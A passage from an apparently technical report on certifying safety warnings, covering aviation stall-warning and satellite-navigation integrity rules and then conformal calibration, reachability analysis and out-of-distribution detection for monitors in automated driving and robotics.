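Regulators also had to define the stall speed by convention. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) has a special rule for aeroplanes with a stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down at a set angle of attack. Their reference stall speed must be at least two knots or 2% above the speed at which the pusher acts. A separate clause requires the warning to come at least three knots or 3% above the reference stall speed, so the two margins add up to the usual five knots or 5%. In 2002 the FAA changed the baseline for these margins, without any change to the wings, by tying the reference stall speed to the speed at which the wing can still carry the aeroplane's full weight.

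The stall rules also limit false alarms. A turn needs more lift, so a warning set too early would sound in ordinary turns. Aeroplanes must be able to turn at specified bank angles without triggering the warning, and a sensor at the early end of its tolerance may reduce those angles by no more than two degrees, according to EASA. The manufacturer normally also has to show the five-knot margin with the sensor at the latest setting expected in production.

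The stall-warning clauses give no figure for the miss rate e. A miss counts as an equipment fault, and EASA asks for a device with "a high degree of reliability", for example two independent systems. That is reasonable as long as the critical angle stays where the tests found it, but ice roughens the wing and makes it stall at a smaller angle. EASA handles this with a catalogue of ice shapes, and the manufacturer must test with the worst of them for each phase of flight. The evidence for icy wings is therefore only as good as the catalogue, and the same problem dominates satellite navigation.

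### An error nobody on board can see

An aeroplane descending through cloud on satellite guidance may be 30 metres too low with nothing in the cockpit to show it. Ground stations in the American Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) and its European counterpart, EGNOS, therefore check the signals by comparing the positions they give with the stations' own precisely surveyed positions. The networks then broadcast corrections and bounds on the remaining error.

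The requirements use five terms:

- The *alert limit* is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate.
- The *protection level* is a bound on the position error that the receiver calculates as it flies. The true error should almost never exceed it.
- The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the alert reaching the pilot.
- *Integrity risk* is the probability that the error goes out of tolerance and no alert arrives in time.
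- *Continuity risk* is the probability that the service drops out unexpectedly during the operation.

ICAO, the United Nations' aviation body, sets the international values. They appear in the *Safety of Life for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) from EUSPA, the EU agency that manages EGNOS. A Category I approach is the more demanding of the two below, and can bring an aeroplane down to 200 feet before the pilot has to see the runway.

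| | Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m | 35 to 10 m |
| Time to alert | 10 s | 6 s |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 s |

For approaches lasting 150 seconds, the continuity figure allows one interruption in 12,500 and the integrity figure allows one undetected dangerous error in five million. The standard thus accepts 400 interrupted approaches for every such error. False alarms cause only some of the interruptions, so the rate allowed for them is lower than one in 12,500.

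Deployed systems have fallen short of ICAO's continuity requirement. In its *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) Service Definition Document* (2023), EUSPA committed to a continuity risk below 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds in the core of Europe. That limit is about one interruption in 1,000 approaches and over twelve times the ICAO value. Across most of the remaining land area, the limit was up to five times as high as in the core. ICAO's guidance still lets authorities publish approaches if they add operational safeguards, such as barring flight plans that depend on satellite guidance alone. EGNOS has no such allowance for the integrity requirement, which EUSPA reports it fully meets.

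### Calculating a protection level

The receiver can't know its own error, but it does know how uncertain each satellite's signal is and how much each satellite affects the result. Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, work through a case with eight satellites. For satellite i, let σᵢ be the broadcast bound on its ranging error, expressed as a standard deviation, and let sᵢ be the vertical position error that one metre of ranging error causes. The vertical protection level is then

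VPL = 5.33 × √(Σ (sᵢσᵢ)²)

The factor is 5.33 because a normally distributed error is more than 5.33 standard deviations from zero about once in ten million times. Satellite 9, for example, has σ = 2.03 m and s = −1.928, so it contributes 3.9 metres. Combining all eight contributions gives 6.25 metres, and multiplying by 5.33 gives a protection level of 33.3 metres.

If the receiver loses satellite 8, low on the horizon, the protection level rises to 48.6 metres, still under the example's 50-metre limit. A Category I approach with a 35-metre limit would have to stop, even though the true error may have been two metres throughout.

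Losing a satellite also changes the weight of each remaining one in the position calculation. A 25-metre fault on satellite 6 shifts the vertical position by four metres when all eight satellites are in use, and by 50 metres without satellite 8. A monitor that checked only the final position from all eight would measure a harmless four-metre error and pass satellite 6. WAAS therefore also checks each satellite's range, where a 25-metre error is more than ten standard deviations. Walter and colleagues found that using only some of the satellites changed the weights by more than 40% in all but two of the 3,726 satellite geometries they searched.

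### How much notice the pilot gets

The receiver withdraws guidance as soon as the protection level exceeds the alert limit, usually while the true error is still too small to be dangerous.

The six-second time to alert covers a worse case, in which the protection level is wrong. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* divides the six seconds into 5.2 for the ground and satellite system and 0.8 for the cockpit display. The clock starts when the true error exceeds the protection level, so the alert gives no advance warning and can come up to six seconds after that point. In six seconds, an aeroplane flying at 140 knots covers about 430 metres and, on a normal three-degree approach, descends 23 metres. The pilot can then climb away and try again, which is a much better fallback than stopping a car in a motorway lane.

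Advance notice comes from a separate check before the flight. Satellites follow known orbits, so an operator can calculate which ones will be in view on arrival and what protection level they will give. If satellite 8 is due for maintenance at that hour, the crew can foresee the 48.6-metre protection level and plan another approach. EUSPA notifies pilots of scheduled events at least 72 hours ahead. It notifies them of unscheduled events within two hours of their occurring, which may be too late for an aeroplane already on its way.

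An availability forecast is reliable only in conditions like those it was based on. EUSPA's 2023 availability maps left out days of strong geomagnetic disturbance, so they describe service in fairly calm conditions. Outages can also be longer. In March 2025 EUSPA withdrew the most precise approach service in the far north (*EGNOS Service Notice #32 LPV-200 service level unavailable above 60°N latitude*, 2025), and it announced the service's full recovery in July. A pre-flight check lets crews plan around such an outage, but it can't replace the alert during the approach, because a satellite may fail after take-off.

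### Justifying one in ten million

Nobody can establish an integrity risk of 10⁻⁷ by counting failures. Even 30 million approaches without a failure would support it with only 95% confidence, and those approaches would mix days with easy conditions and days with hard ones. The FAA had doubts about the original WAAS design in late 1999 and set up a panel of experts to examine it. Over the following two years, the panel changed several components that could not be shown to have the required integrity. Walter and colleagues describe the method the panel developed.

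The panel began by listing threats, including faulty satellite clocks, distorted signals, atmospheric disturbances, reflections near the ground stations and errors in the system's own software. For each threat, the engineers had to describe what it was, how large it could get and how likely it was. They could leave out a threat only if it was physically impossible or extremely improbable.

The engineers next set a bound on each threat, a step at which ordinary statistics can badly understate the risk. Walter and colleagues simulate 3,000 errors, of which 2,900 have a variance of one and 100 have a variance of four. If an analyst fits a single normal distribution to all of them, its standard deviation is 1.05, and a bound at 5.33 standard deviations lies at 5.6. Errors from the wider group exceed that bound about 0.5% of the time, so the overall risk is roughly 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, some 1,700 times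 the target. The data would probably not reveal this, because a sample of 3,000 contains an average of only 0.5 errors beyond the bound. The engineers therefore also need physical knowledge of when errors grow, and data from the worst conditions, such as the peak of the eleven-year solar cycle.

Finally, each threat gets a share of the total allowed risk. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026), a history of how the system handles that layer of the upper atmosphere, gives the ionosphere's share as 2.25 × 10⁻⁸ out of 10⁻⁷, leaving 7.75 × 10⁻⁸ for everything else. If each threat stays within its share, the total risk stays within its limit even when faults tend to occur together, because the probability that at least one threat causes a miss can't exceed the sum of the shares. Errors that are tolerable individually but dangerous when added together need their own analysis.

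The monitor can meet the final figure while missing a much larger share of faults, because the faults are rare. CAAP's *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6 ICAO Annex 10* (2019), a Philippine copy of the international standard, puts the probability of a major satellite fault without a prompt alert from GPS itself at no more than 10⁻⁵ per hour. If that holds for each of eight satellites, the probability of such a fault during a 150-second approach is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. If these faults are allotted a tenth of the Category I budget, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, the monitor may miss 0.6% of them.

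Averaging is dangerous here, as it was for the mixture of motorway ends and unlisted conditions. The requirement applies to every approach, so low risk on calm days can't offset high risk on a stormy one. GPS World calls this *specific risk*, meaning that the analyst assumes any credible event someone could have known about is certain to happen. Walter and colleagues permit averaging only over conditions that are rare and random, and that neither a pilot's habits nor a measurement would reveal. The continuity requirement is looser because it applies to the average risk over time, according to CAAP's *MC 38 16 Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6 incorporating Am 85* (2023).

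### The storms of 2003

The ionosphere is a layer of charged particles that delays satellite signals. WAAS estimates the delay from measurements at scattered points, so a disturbance between those points can go undetected. To account for such disturbances, its engineers used records of past storms to tabulate the worst estimation errors by how sparse and lopsided the measurements were. They also deleted measurements from the records to find out how large an error could have gone undetected with a worse arrangement of stations.

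WAAS entered service on 10 July 2003 with a table built from disturbances in 2000 and 2001. An exceptional solar storm struck at the end of October, and another followed in November. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* reports that these two storms led to a new component, the extreme storm detector. When it trips, WAAS stops broadcasting the data that receivers need for ionospheric corrections. The first upgrade of the table, which covered both storms, entered service in September 2007, and five more have followed.

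A careful panel using good physics approved a threat list that needed a major addition within four months of use. The engineers could correct it because the network of surveyed stations records the true delays whether or not the system raises an alert. This let them replay the storms and measure every error that the old table would have failed to catch. However, the table is based on the worst errors in about 25 years of data, and the next storm could exceed them.

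The panel considered basing WAAS's error bounds only on how sparse the measurements were. This would have been safe, but the bounds would have been so large that the service would rarely have been available. Also accounting for how lopsided the measurements were let WAAS reserve large bounds for the cases that needed them.

### What carries over to learned systems

A car maker could adopt much of this. It could state a lead time for each kind of exit and show that it holds at the latest setting of the sensors. It could divide a total risk among fog, road works and sensor faults, although the size of that total is a separate question for road vehicles, and accept a separate limit on false alarms. The rule about averaging also applies, so an analyst may not average foggy drives with sunny ones, because a camera can observe fog.

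Rarity would help the car much less. If the car leaves its envelope once in 100 hours, it does so 125 times as often as the eight satellites in the example develop a fault. To reach the same risk, its monitor's probability of missing an event has to be 125 times lower.

A learned system also has no equivalent of the angle-of-attack vane, since no instrument measures how close it is to its next mistake. Distance from the edge of the specified cone would have been a poor substitute for the runway-finding network, which was wrong about as often inside the cone as outside it. Lift changes smoothly with weight, so tests at a few weights give some information about the weights in between, but a neural network may read one picture correctly and misread a very similar one.

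The other obstacle is listing the threats. Satellite signals pass through a few physical stages, and engineers can ask what might go wrong at each. Even so, the list isn't entirely fixed. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes how an attacker could forge the correction messages themselves without overpowering any existing signal. On a public road, the list would have to include everything that people, animals, weather and loose cargo might do.

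Fog lies somewhere between the two. Visibility is measured in metres, and a test team can find the visibility below which a car no longer detects a stationary lorry in time to brake. For conditions like this, a maker could set a margin much as EASA does for stalls, provided it can produce or find enough fog for the tests. A maker cannot set a margin for a condition nobody has listed, and there is no surveyed station beside the road to record what the car's monitor missed.

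## What can be proved about a warning

Engineers could bound the errors of a satellite signal because they understood how each fault behaves. Nobody understands a neural network's mistakes that well, but some mathematical guarantees don't require that understanding. A maker can calibrate a warning on past failures, or calculate how quickly conditions could leave the operating envelope. There is also a theorem about what a monitor can learn when it has seen no failures. Each result depends on an assumption that an inspector has to check separately.

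### Setting a threshold from past failures

Suppose a monitor scores every moment of driving, and a low score means danger. The score might be the predicted distance to the nearest vehicle a few seconds from now. The monitor warns when the score is at or below a threshold. The maker wants to set the threshold so that the miss rate is at most e.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that does this by ranking. The maker collects N situations that ended badly and looks up the score the monitor gave in each of them, T seconds before the end. The maker then sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the k-th, where

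k = (N + 1)(1 − e), rounded up.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If a new situation that will also end badly comes from the same source as the other N, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is above the k-th, so the probability of a miss is at most (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), which never exceeds e.

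Here, "from the same source" means that the N + 1 cases must be *exchangeable*, or equally likely to have arrived in any order. Chance alone must determine which cases the maker used for calibration and which one came later.

The k-th score exists only if k is no larger than N, which requires

N ≥ 1/e − 1.

Proving a miss rate of 5% therefore requires at least 19 failures, and proving 0.1% requires at least 999. With 19 failures, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd failure that looked harmless T seconds beforehand can raise it and cause many false alarms. With 99, the threshold is the 95th lowest score, so the four oddest cases do not raise it.

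Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply the method to warning systems in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. A simulator predicts what will happen without a warning, and the monitor scores that prediction. Their version of the algorithm needs slightly more than 1/e − 1 failures, but they suggest about 30 for a 5% target to limit false alarms.

A maker with too few failures also faces a proven minimum rate of false alarms. Any rule that relies only on the ranking of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of e must raise a false alarm in at least 1 − (N + 1)e of all safe situations, where N is the number of failures. With 30 failures and a claimed miss rate of 0.1%, the monitor would raise a false alarm in at least about 97% of safe situations.

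The calibration cases have to show what happens without a warning. That outcome cannot be observed once a driver takes over, so the cases must come from simulation or from recordings in which nobody intervened. Failures also take a long time to collect. A car that leaves its envelope once every 100 hours needs about 1,900 hours to produce 19 exits and nearly 100,000 hours to produce 999.

### A driver warning and a robot gripper

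Luo and colleagues tested a driver warning on two public collections of recorded driving. nuScenes has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and the collection from the ride-hailing company Lyft has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An off-the-shelf program predicted where the surrounding traffic would go. The score was the predicted distance to another road user, weighted so that one straight ahead counted as closer than one to the side. A situation was unsafe if the true distance fell below a set limit, even if there was no crash.

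The calibration sets contained only about 50 to 70 unsafe situations. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound, one or two percentage points from the target. On nuScenes the monitor raised false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. That is a good result, but the number of false alarms per hour depends on how often the car checks. At one check every ten seconds, even 0.5% would come to 1.8 false alarms an hour.

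The second test concerned a robot arm that picks up objects. A neural network estimated the probability that a grasp would succeed, and Luo and colleagues used this estimate as the score. They then replaced part or all of it with random noise:

| Score | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False alarms among successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimate | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Network's estimate | 10% | 10% | 4% |
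| Pure noise | various | within the bound | 90–95% |

The last row shows that the guarantee depends little on the monitor's quality. Even a random number generator can meet any target for e, because the calibration moves the threshold until the monitor warns nearly every time. A certificate that gave only the conformal miss rate would be true even of this monitor. The false alarm rate f has to be measured separately.

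### Warning at some point in a whole journey

The ranking argument applies to one moment, but a monitor checks throughout a journey. Feldman and colleagues extend the guarantee to whole journeys in work with quadcopters, small drones with four rotors.

A person watches simulated flights and stops each one when it first looks unsafe. The method records the drone's last state, such as its position, angle and speed, as an *error state*. For each of the N error states, it calculates the distance to the nearest other error state. It sorts these distances and takes the k-th, r, using the formula above. In later flights, the monitor warns whenever the drone's state is within r of any error state, so the alarm region is a set of overlapping balls centred on the error states. An improved version warns when the drone's state resembles the error states more than it resembles states from the safe flights.

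The theorem states that if a flight becomes unsafe, the probability that it gave no alert at any point is at most e. This holds because a flight without any alert also had no alert in its final, unsafe state. That state comes from the same source as the recorded error states, so the probability of no alert there is at most e. Checking at other moments too can only reduce misses, though it adds chances for a false alarm.

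If a share β of all flights becomes unsafe and the warning has a miss rate of at most e, then at most e × β of all flights become unsafe without warning. For a car that leaves its envelope on 1% of trips, a miss rate of at most 5% would mean that it leaves without warning on at most one trip in 2,000.

The theorem allows the alert to come at the error state itself, with no lead time. To fix this, Feldman and colleagues mention marking the state recorded several steps before the failure as unsafe. If the maker marks the state exactly T seconds before each failure, the same proof shows that a warning will come at that moment with probability at least 1 − e. A certificate needs a guarantee in this form. Marking earlier states will probably cause more false alarms, since a drone ten seconds from a crash looks much more like a safe drone than one about to hit a pillar does.

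In one set of simulations, the drone's planner did not know about four obstacles, and 52% of the flights used for calibration ended in a collision. The researchers calibrated on 25 failures and repeated the experiment 20 times, with 500 test flights. The share of flights that failed without a warning stayed within e × β.

In another experiment, a neural network steered the drone through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Each of 20 repetitions used 30 of these unsafe flights for calibration and left only 15 for testing. The average share of unsafe flights that the monitor failed to flag was below the target for all four methods of condensing the images, but a single failure in a repetition amounted to 6.7%. The guarantee also depends on the observer's judgement. If the observer doesn't notice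 a danger, the monitor has no error states from which to learn it.

### Forecasting a broken rule

Some limits apply over a period of time, such as "stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead for the next five seconds". In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) calibrate forecasts of whether a system will break a rule like this. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such rules.

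Each run has a margin, positive if the system kept the rule and negative if it broke it. In the example, the margin is the smallest gap during the five seconds, minus 20 metres. A predictor estimates the margin from what has happened so far. On N recorded runs, the maker subtracts the true margin from each estimate, sorts these errors and takes the k-th smallest, C. For a new run, the true margin is at least the estimate minus C, with probability at least 1 − e. The monitor warns unless this lower bound is positive.

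Suppose the predicted smallest gap is 27 metres, so the estimated margin is 7 metres. If C is 9 metres, the margin could be as low as −2 metres, so the monitor warns. A better predictor might have a C of 4 metres, in which case the margin would be at least 3 metres and the monitor would not warn.

This method doesn't require any failures among the recorded runs, but here e limits the share of *all* runs that break the rule without a warning, whereas the miss rate is a share of only the runs that break it. If 1% of runs break the rule, a monitor with e = 1% could miss every one of them. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% at that failure rate, the maker would have to set e to 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 runs. Collecting 19 failures for the earlier method would take about 1,900 runs, so this method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

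### One monitor can be worse than the average

A conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the maker might have collected. The maker has only one, and the error rate of the monitor built from it may be higher or lower than e.

Take the smallest case, 19 failures for a 5% miss rate, where the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. This monitor misses more than 5% of bad situations if all 19 scores happened to fall in the lower 95% of the range of scores that bad situations produce. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. With 999 failures and a 0.1% target it is nearly the same, about 37%. An authority that approved many such monitors would get 5% on average, but more than a third of them would individually fail the standard. (With 59 failures and the threshold still at the highest score, the 38% would fall to 5%.)

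The experiments show this spread. For a 6% target on the Lyft data, Luo and colleagues report that the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 across the 100 trials, which they consider very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, over half the target. The theoretical value for 50 calibration cases is about 3.3 points, and the limited size of the test sets probably explains the rest.

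The guarantee also averages over types of situation, so a monitor can meet it while missing most failures in rain, if such failures are uncommon. Luo and colleagues list a guarantee that holds with or without rain as future work.

Missed warnings can also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly affects an individual driver, who will seldom face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet. For example, if an unusual fog bank causes the monitor in one car to miss a warning, it may do the same in every car that drives through the fog that morning.

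### When new cases come from somewhere else

Exchangeability is weaker than the usual assumption that all cases are independent. Trajectories within one scene are correlated, so Luo and colleagues took one at random from each scene and treated different scenes as distinct enough to be exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if a maker calibrates the warning in Boston and Singapore and sells the car in northern Norway. It can also fail after a software update, because the new software may make different mistakes.

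Responding to the warnings can also invalidate the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues tried forbidding a drone's planner to enter the alarm region. In a 50-flight comparison, collisions fell from 52% to 32% of flights, but the remaining ones moved to the corners of the obstacles, which the region didn't cover, so the monitor missed them. Using the planner as normal until the drone was about to enter the region, then switching to a recorded safe flight, reduced collisions to 14%. This suggests that carmakers should calibrate the monitor on the driving system as it will be used, and recalibrate if they change how the system reacts to warnings.

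A proof can tolerate a shift in conditions if someone can say how large the shift is. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. For failures before and after the shift, Feldman and colleagues derive the bound

miss rate ≤ e + (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1).

With 25 calibration failures, e at 5% and d at 10%, the miss rate could be as high as 23%. A simpler argument usually gives a tighter bound when the threshold stays fixed after calibration. The monitor then misses a fixed set of situations, and by the definition of d, the shift can raise that set's probability by at most d. The miss rate is therefore at most e + d, or 15% in this example.

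Under either bound, a small shift uses up most of the allowed miss rate. Suppose the authority requires a miss rate of 5%. If d is 1%, the maker can calibrate for 4%, which takes 24 failures instead of 19. If d is 5% or more, no number of calibration failures will prove the claim. The maker has to supply d before the new failures happen, so d can only come from an argument about how the new conditions differ from the old.

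The argument is easiest when the types of failure stay the same and only their proportions change. In that case, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions. For example, if 80% of failures were due to rain and 20% to glare, and the split becomes 60/40, d is at most 20%.

Feldman and colleagues tested such a change by starting the drone in different parts of the room, so that it hit different obstacles. When the calibration set included both types of collision, even in a 25/75 split, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target for every mixture they tried. When the set included only one type, the miss rate rose steeply as the other became more common. The bound therefore seems too pessimistic for new mixtures of known failures, but realistic for new types of failure.

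A maker can calibrate separately for rain and for glare, so that each guarantee holds regardless of how often the two occur. A 5% miss rate then requires at least 19 failures of each type.

### Calculating where the system could end up

*Reachability analysis* needs no data from past failures. It calculates every state the system could reach within T seconds, given its current state and a model of how that state can change. The monitor warns if any of those states lies outside the operating envelope. If the model includes everything that can happen, the monitor can't miss an exit, so e is zero.

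Fog gives an example with a single number. Suppose a car can drive safely as long as visibility is at least 100 metres, and that visibility never falls faster than r metres per second. If visibility is now V, then in T seconds it will be somewhere at or above V − rT. The monitor therefore has to warn as soon as

V ≤ 100 + rT.

For a lead time of ten seconds and r = 5, the threshold is 150 metres. If visibility falls from there at the full five metres per second, it reaches 100 metres ten seconds later, and a slower fall gives the driver more time.

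The guarantee holds only if r is accurate. When a car drives into the edge of a fog bank at 100 km/h, visibility might drop by 20 metres every second. It would then fall from 150 to 100 metres in 2.5 seconds, a quarter of the required lead time. The calculation is correct, but the model does not include fog banks with sharp edges.

The maker could set r to 20, which moves the threshold to 300 metres. The ten seconds are then safe even at the edge of the fog bank, but the monitor also warns on every hazy day when visibility settles at 250 metres. Measurement uncertainty makes this worse, because if the sensor may overestimate visibility by 30 metres, the threshold has to rise by another 30.

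An aeroplane's stall warning uses the same arithmetic, but the aeroplane's mass and drag limit how quickly it can slow down, and test pilots can check the faster cases. A manufacturer has no comparable limit to look up for how quickly fog can reduce visibility.

A model of real traffic has to track many variables, including the position and speed of every nearby vehicle. If it allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, then any oncoming car on a two-lane road could swerve across within seconds, and the monitor would warn constantly. Assuming that drivers stay in their lanes removes these false alarms, but the guarantee then doesn't cover drivers who leave their lanes. Regulation 157 makes the modelling easier by requiring a barrier between opposing traffic, so the model can leave out oncoming cars.

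A maker with no reliable limit for r could estimate one from records. Suppose the maker has 19 recorded drives into fog and sets r to the fastest fall in visibility among them. By the ranking argument, visibility on a new drive into fog from the same source will fall faster than r with probability at most 5%. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic and depends on exchangeability, but the assumed limit on how fast visibility falls is based on data.

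### Learning the unfamiliar from the familiar

Both approaches so far require information about the danger, either from past failures or from a model. In an open environment the maker may have neither, but does have plenty of ordinary driving data. A monitor could learn from this data what ordinary inputs look like and warn about everything else, which is called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated when this can work.

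In their setting, a learner trains only on ordinary inputs, then has to tell ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones in a mixture of unknown proportion. They call the problem *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough ordinary data, comes arbitrarily close to the best performance its type of model allows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs in a stated set of possibilities.

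If that set contains every possible combination, Fang and colleagues prove that the problem isn't learnable for any model that can give more than one answer. The difficulty arises when some inputs could be either ordinary or unfamiliar. Suppose slightly hazy pictures make up 10% of ordinary inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and let α be the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar. A monitor that accepts hazy pictures misclassifies 0.5α of all inputs, while one that rejects them misclassifies 0.1(1 − α). Accepting them therefore produces fewer errors only if α is below 1/6. Ordinary data contain no information about α, so they can't determine which monitor is better.

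Fang and colleagues show that the problem often remains even when ordinary and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Their second theorem concerns models whose flexibility is limited by a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that a model can divide into two groups in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, and in ordinary machine learning this is enough to make a problem learnable. It is not enough here if the model can accept infinitely many inputs and any given input could be rejected by some version of it. The unfamiliar inputs may lie in the gaps between the training examples, however small those gaps are.

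A later version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), considers a less demanding measure. The monitor only has to rank inputs, and it is judged by the probability that a random ordinary input ranks above a random unfamiliar one. This removes α from the problem, but similar impossibility theorems hold.

The same papers describe conditions that make the problem learnable again:

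- *The number of possible inputs is finite.* If ordinary and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a standard type of neural network. Digital images technically meet it. But even the 50-by-50-pixel colour images from the drone experiment have 7,500 values each, and with 256 levels per value the number of possible images has over 18,000 digits. A theorem about unlimited data is little help there.
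- *The possibilities are compatible.* Suppose the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many candidates for what "ordinary" means. The problem is then learnable exactly when, for each candidate, a single rule does nearly as well as possible on the ordinary inputs and on every type of unfamiliar input that might accompany them.

Fang and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar images can work when they differ clearly in content and style from the ordinary ones, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fog on a familiar road is a hard case by this standard, because the content is the same and the style changes gradually.

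In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that limited flexibility would be enough to make detection learnable if some version of the model could separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly. Their counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. However many accepted numbers the learner sees, it can't tell which one is forbidden. They also show that when the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) on every problem, where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share is 10%, the bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error rate for a monitor that never warns.

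Assumptions about the inputs make stronger guarantees possible. Suppose the maker knows that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every ordinary one. The monitor can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill in the ordinary region. A known limit on how abruptly the density of either type of input can change has a similar effect.

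Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two strengths of guarantee. With the stronger, the maker can calculate in advance how much data is enough. With the weaker, the algorithm will eventually stop with a good monitor, but nobody can say beforehand when. Knowing τ gives only the weaker guarantee, unless the maker also knows a limit on how far apart two ordinary inputs can be. The stronger guarantee is far more useful for planning a certification programme, but the amount of data needed may still be enormous. If ordinary driving varies in ten independent respects and each needs ten steps to cover, there are ten billion combinations.

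These negative results are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which holds even for a score that is random noise. Conformal calibration uses examples of the failures it must catch and limits only the miss rate. Fang's learner has no such examples and must keep both misses and false alarms low. A monitor that always warns misses nothing, but its false alarms make it a failure in Fang's setting.

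### Which exits the proofs cover

| Method | Assumption to check | Exit on a map or timetable | Forecast exit | Unlisted exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The model includes every possible change | Covered | Covered if the limits on change are right | Not covered |
| Conformal calibration | New failures come from the same source as the old | Seldom needed | Covered, given enough failures of each type | Covered only as part of an average |
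| Detection learned from ordinary data | A known gap separates ordinary from unfamiliar inputs | Not needed | Doubtful, since weather changes gradually | Covered only if the gap exists |

Reachability analysis suits the end of a motorway because the model is simple. The junction doesn't move, and the car can't approach it faster than its top speed. The remaining risks are errors in the map and in the car's estimated position, and the maker can add a margin for the position error.

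For rain and fog, conformal calibration looks more practical than reachability because it uses a count of actual failures instead of a guess about the worst possible weather. The maker must still show that the failures came from the same kinds of roads and weather that customers will encounter, and from the same version of the software.

Conformal calibration doesn't require a list of the conditions that cause failures, so in principle it extends to exits with unlisted causes. But these exits may be so few that a monitor can miss all of them and still meet its overall target. A separate 5% guarantee for them would require at least 19 failures from conditions that nobody had thought of. The maker could then add those conditions to the list, but the guarantee would still not cover the next unforeseen one.

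## Experiments with monitors on recorded data and in simulation

Conformal calibration can keep the miss rate low even for a monitor that scores situations at random, but such a monitor warns almost all the time. A useful monitor needs a score that rises before trouble and stays low otherwise. Researchers have built scores from forecasts, camera images, disagreement between neural networks, past takeovers and the state of the vehicle's parts. They test these scores on recordings and in simulators, where they can see how a run ends when nobody takes over.

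### Forecasting the written limits

The most direct approach is to forecast the quantities that the operational design domain (ODD) limits. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, describe a monitor with two levels of alert. It works in four steps:

1. The sensors measure the ODD variables, such as visibility.
2. A statistical model forecasts their values several steps ahead, for example ten steps of half a second.
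3. The monitor calculates the probability that the forecast values lie outside the ODD. It gives a standard warning above one threshold and a critical warning above a higher one.
4. After a critical warning, the system compares how well it and the driver would probably cope. It hands over if the driver would do better, and otherwise makes an emergency stop.

One of their forecasting models is a random walk, in which each step adds a random change to the last value. Suppose visibility is 150 metres, the limit is 100 metres, and the change per half-second has a standard deviation of 10 metres. Over five seconds, or ten steps, the standard deviation grows to 10 × √10, or about 32 metres. The probability that visibility will be below the limit in five seconds is then 5.7%. If the threshold is 5% for a standard warning and 20% for a critical one, the car gives a standard warning. At 125 metres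 the probability is 21%, and the warning becomes critical.

In the same model, the monitor warns unnecessarily on more hazy days as the lead time increases. With a 5% threshold, it has to warn at 152 metres to predict five seconds ahead, at 174 metres for ten seconds and at 204 metres for 20.

Ríos Insua and colleagues tried the method on a toy road made of cells, some with rocks or puddles. After a clear cell, the next one has a puddle 5% of the time, and after a puddle 40% of the time. The car's sensors detect a puddle only one cell ahead, so the monitor has to forecast the cells beyond. It raises an alarm if the probability of a puddle two or three cells ahead exceeds 25%. Once the monitor has learned the true probabilities, only a puddle directly ahead can raise the forecast above that threshold. It therefore warns of the second puddle in a row but never of the first, so even with a perfect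 model of the road it can't forecast the 60% of puddles that are the first in their row.

The simulation also suggests that a warning can cause harm if it hands control to a distracted driver. In 1,000 runs, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. Crashes and skids fell substantially when the researchers raised the alarm thresholds and let the system take control back sooner from a distracted driver. They counted crashes, skids and handover requests, but did not measure a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

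### Unfamiliar pictures

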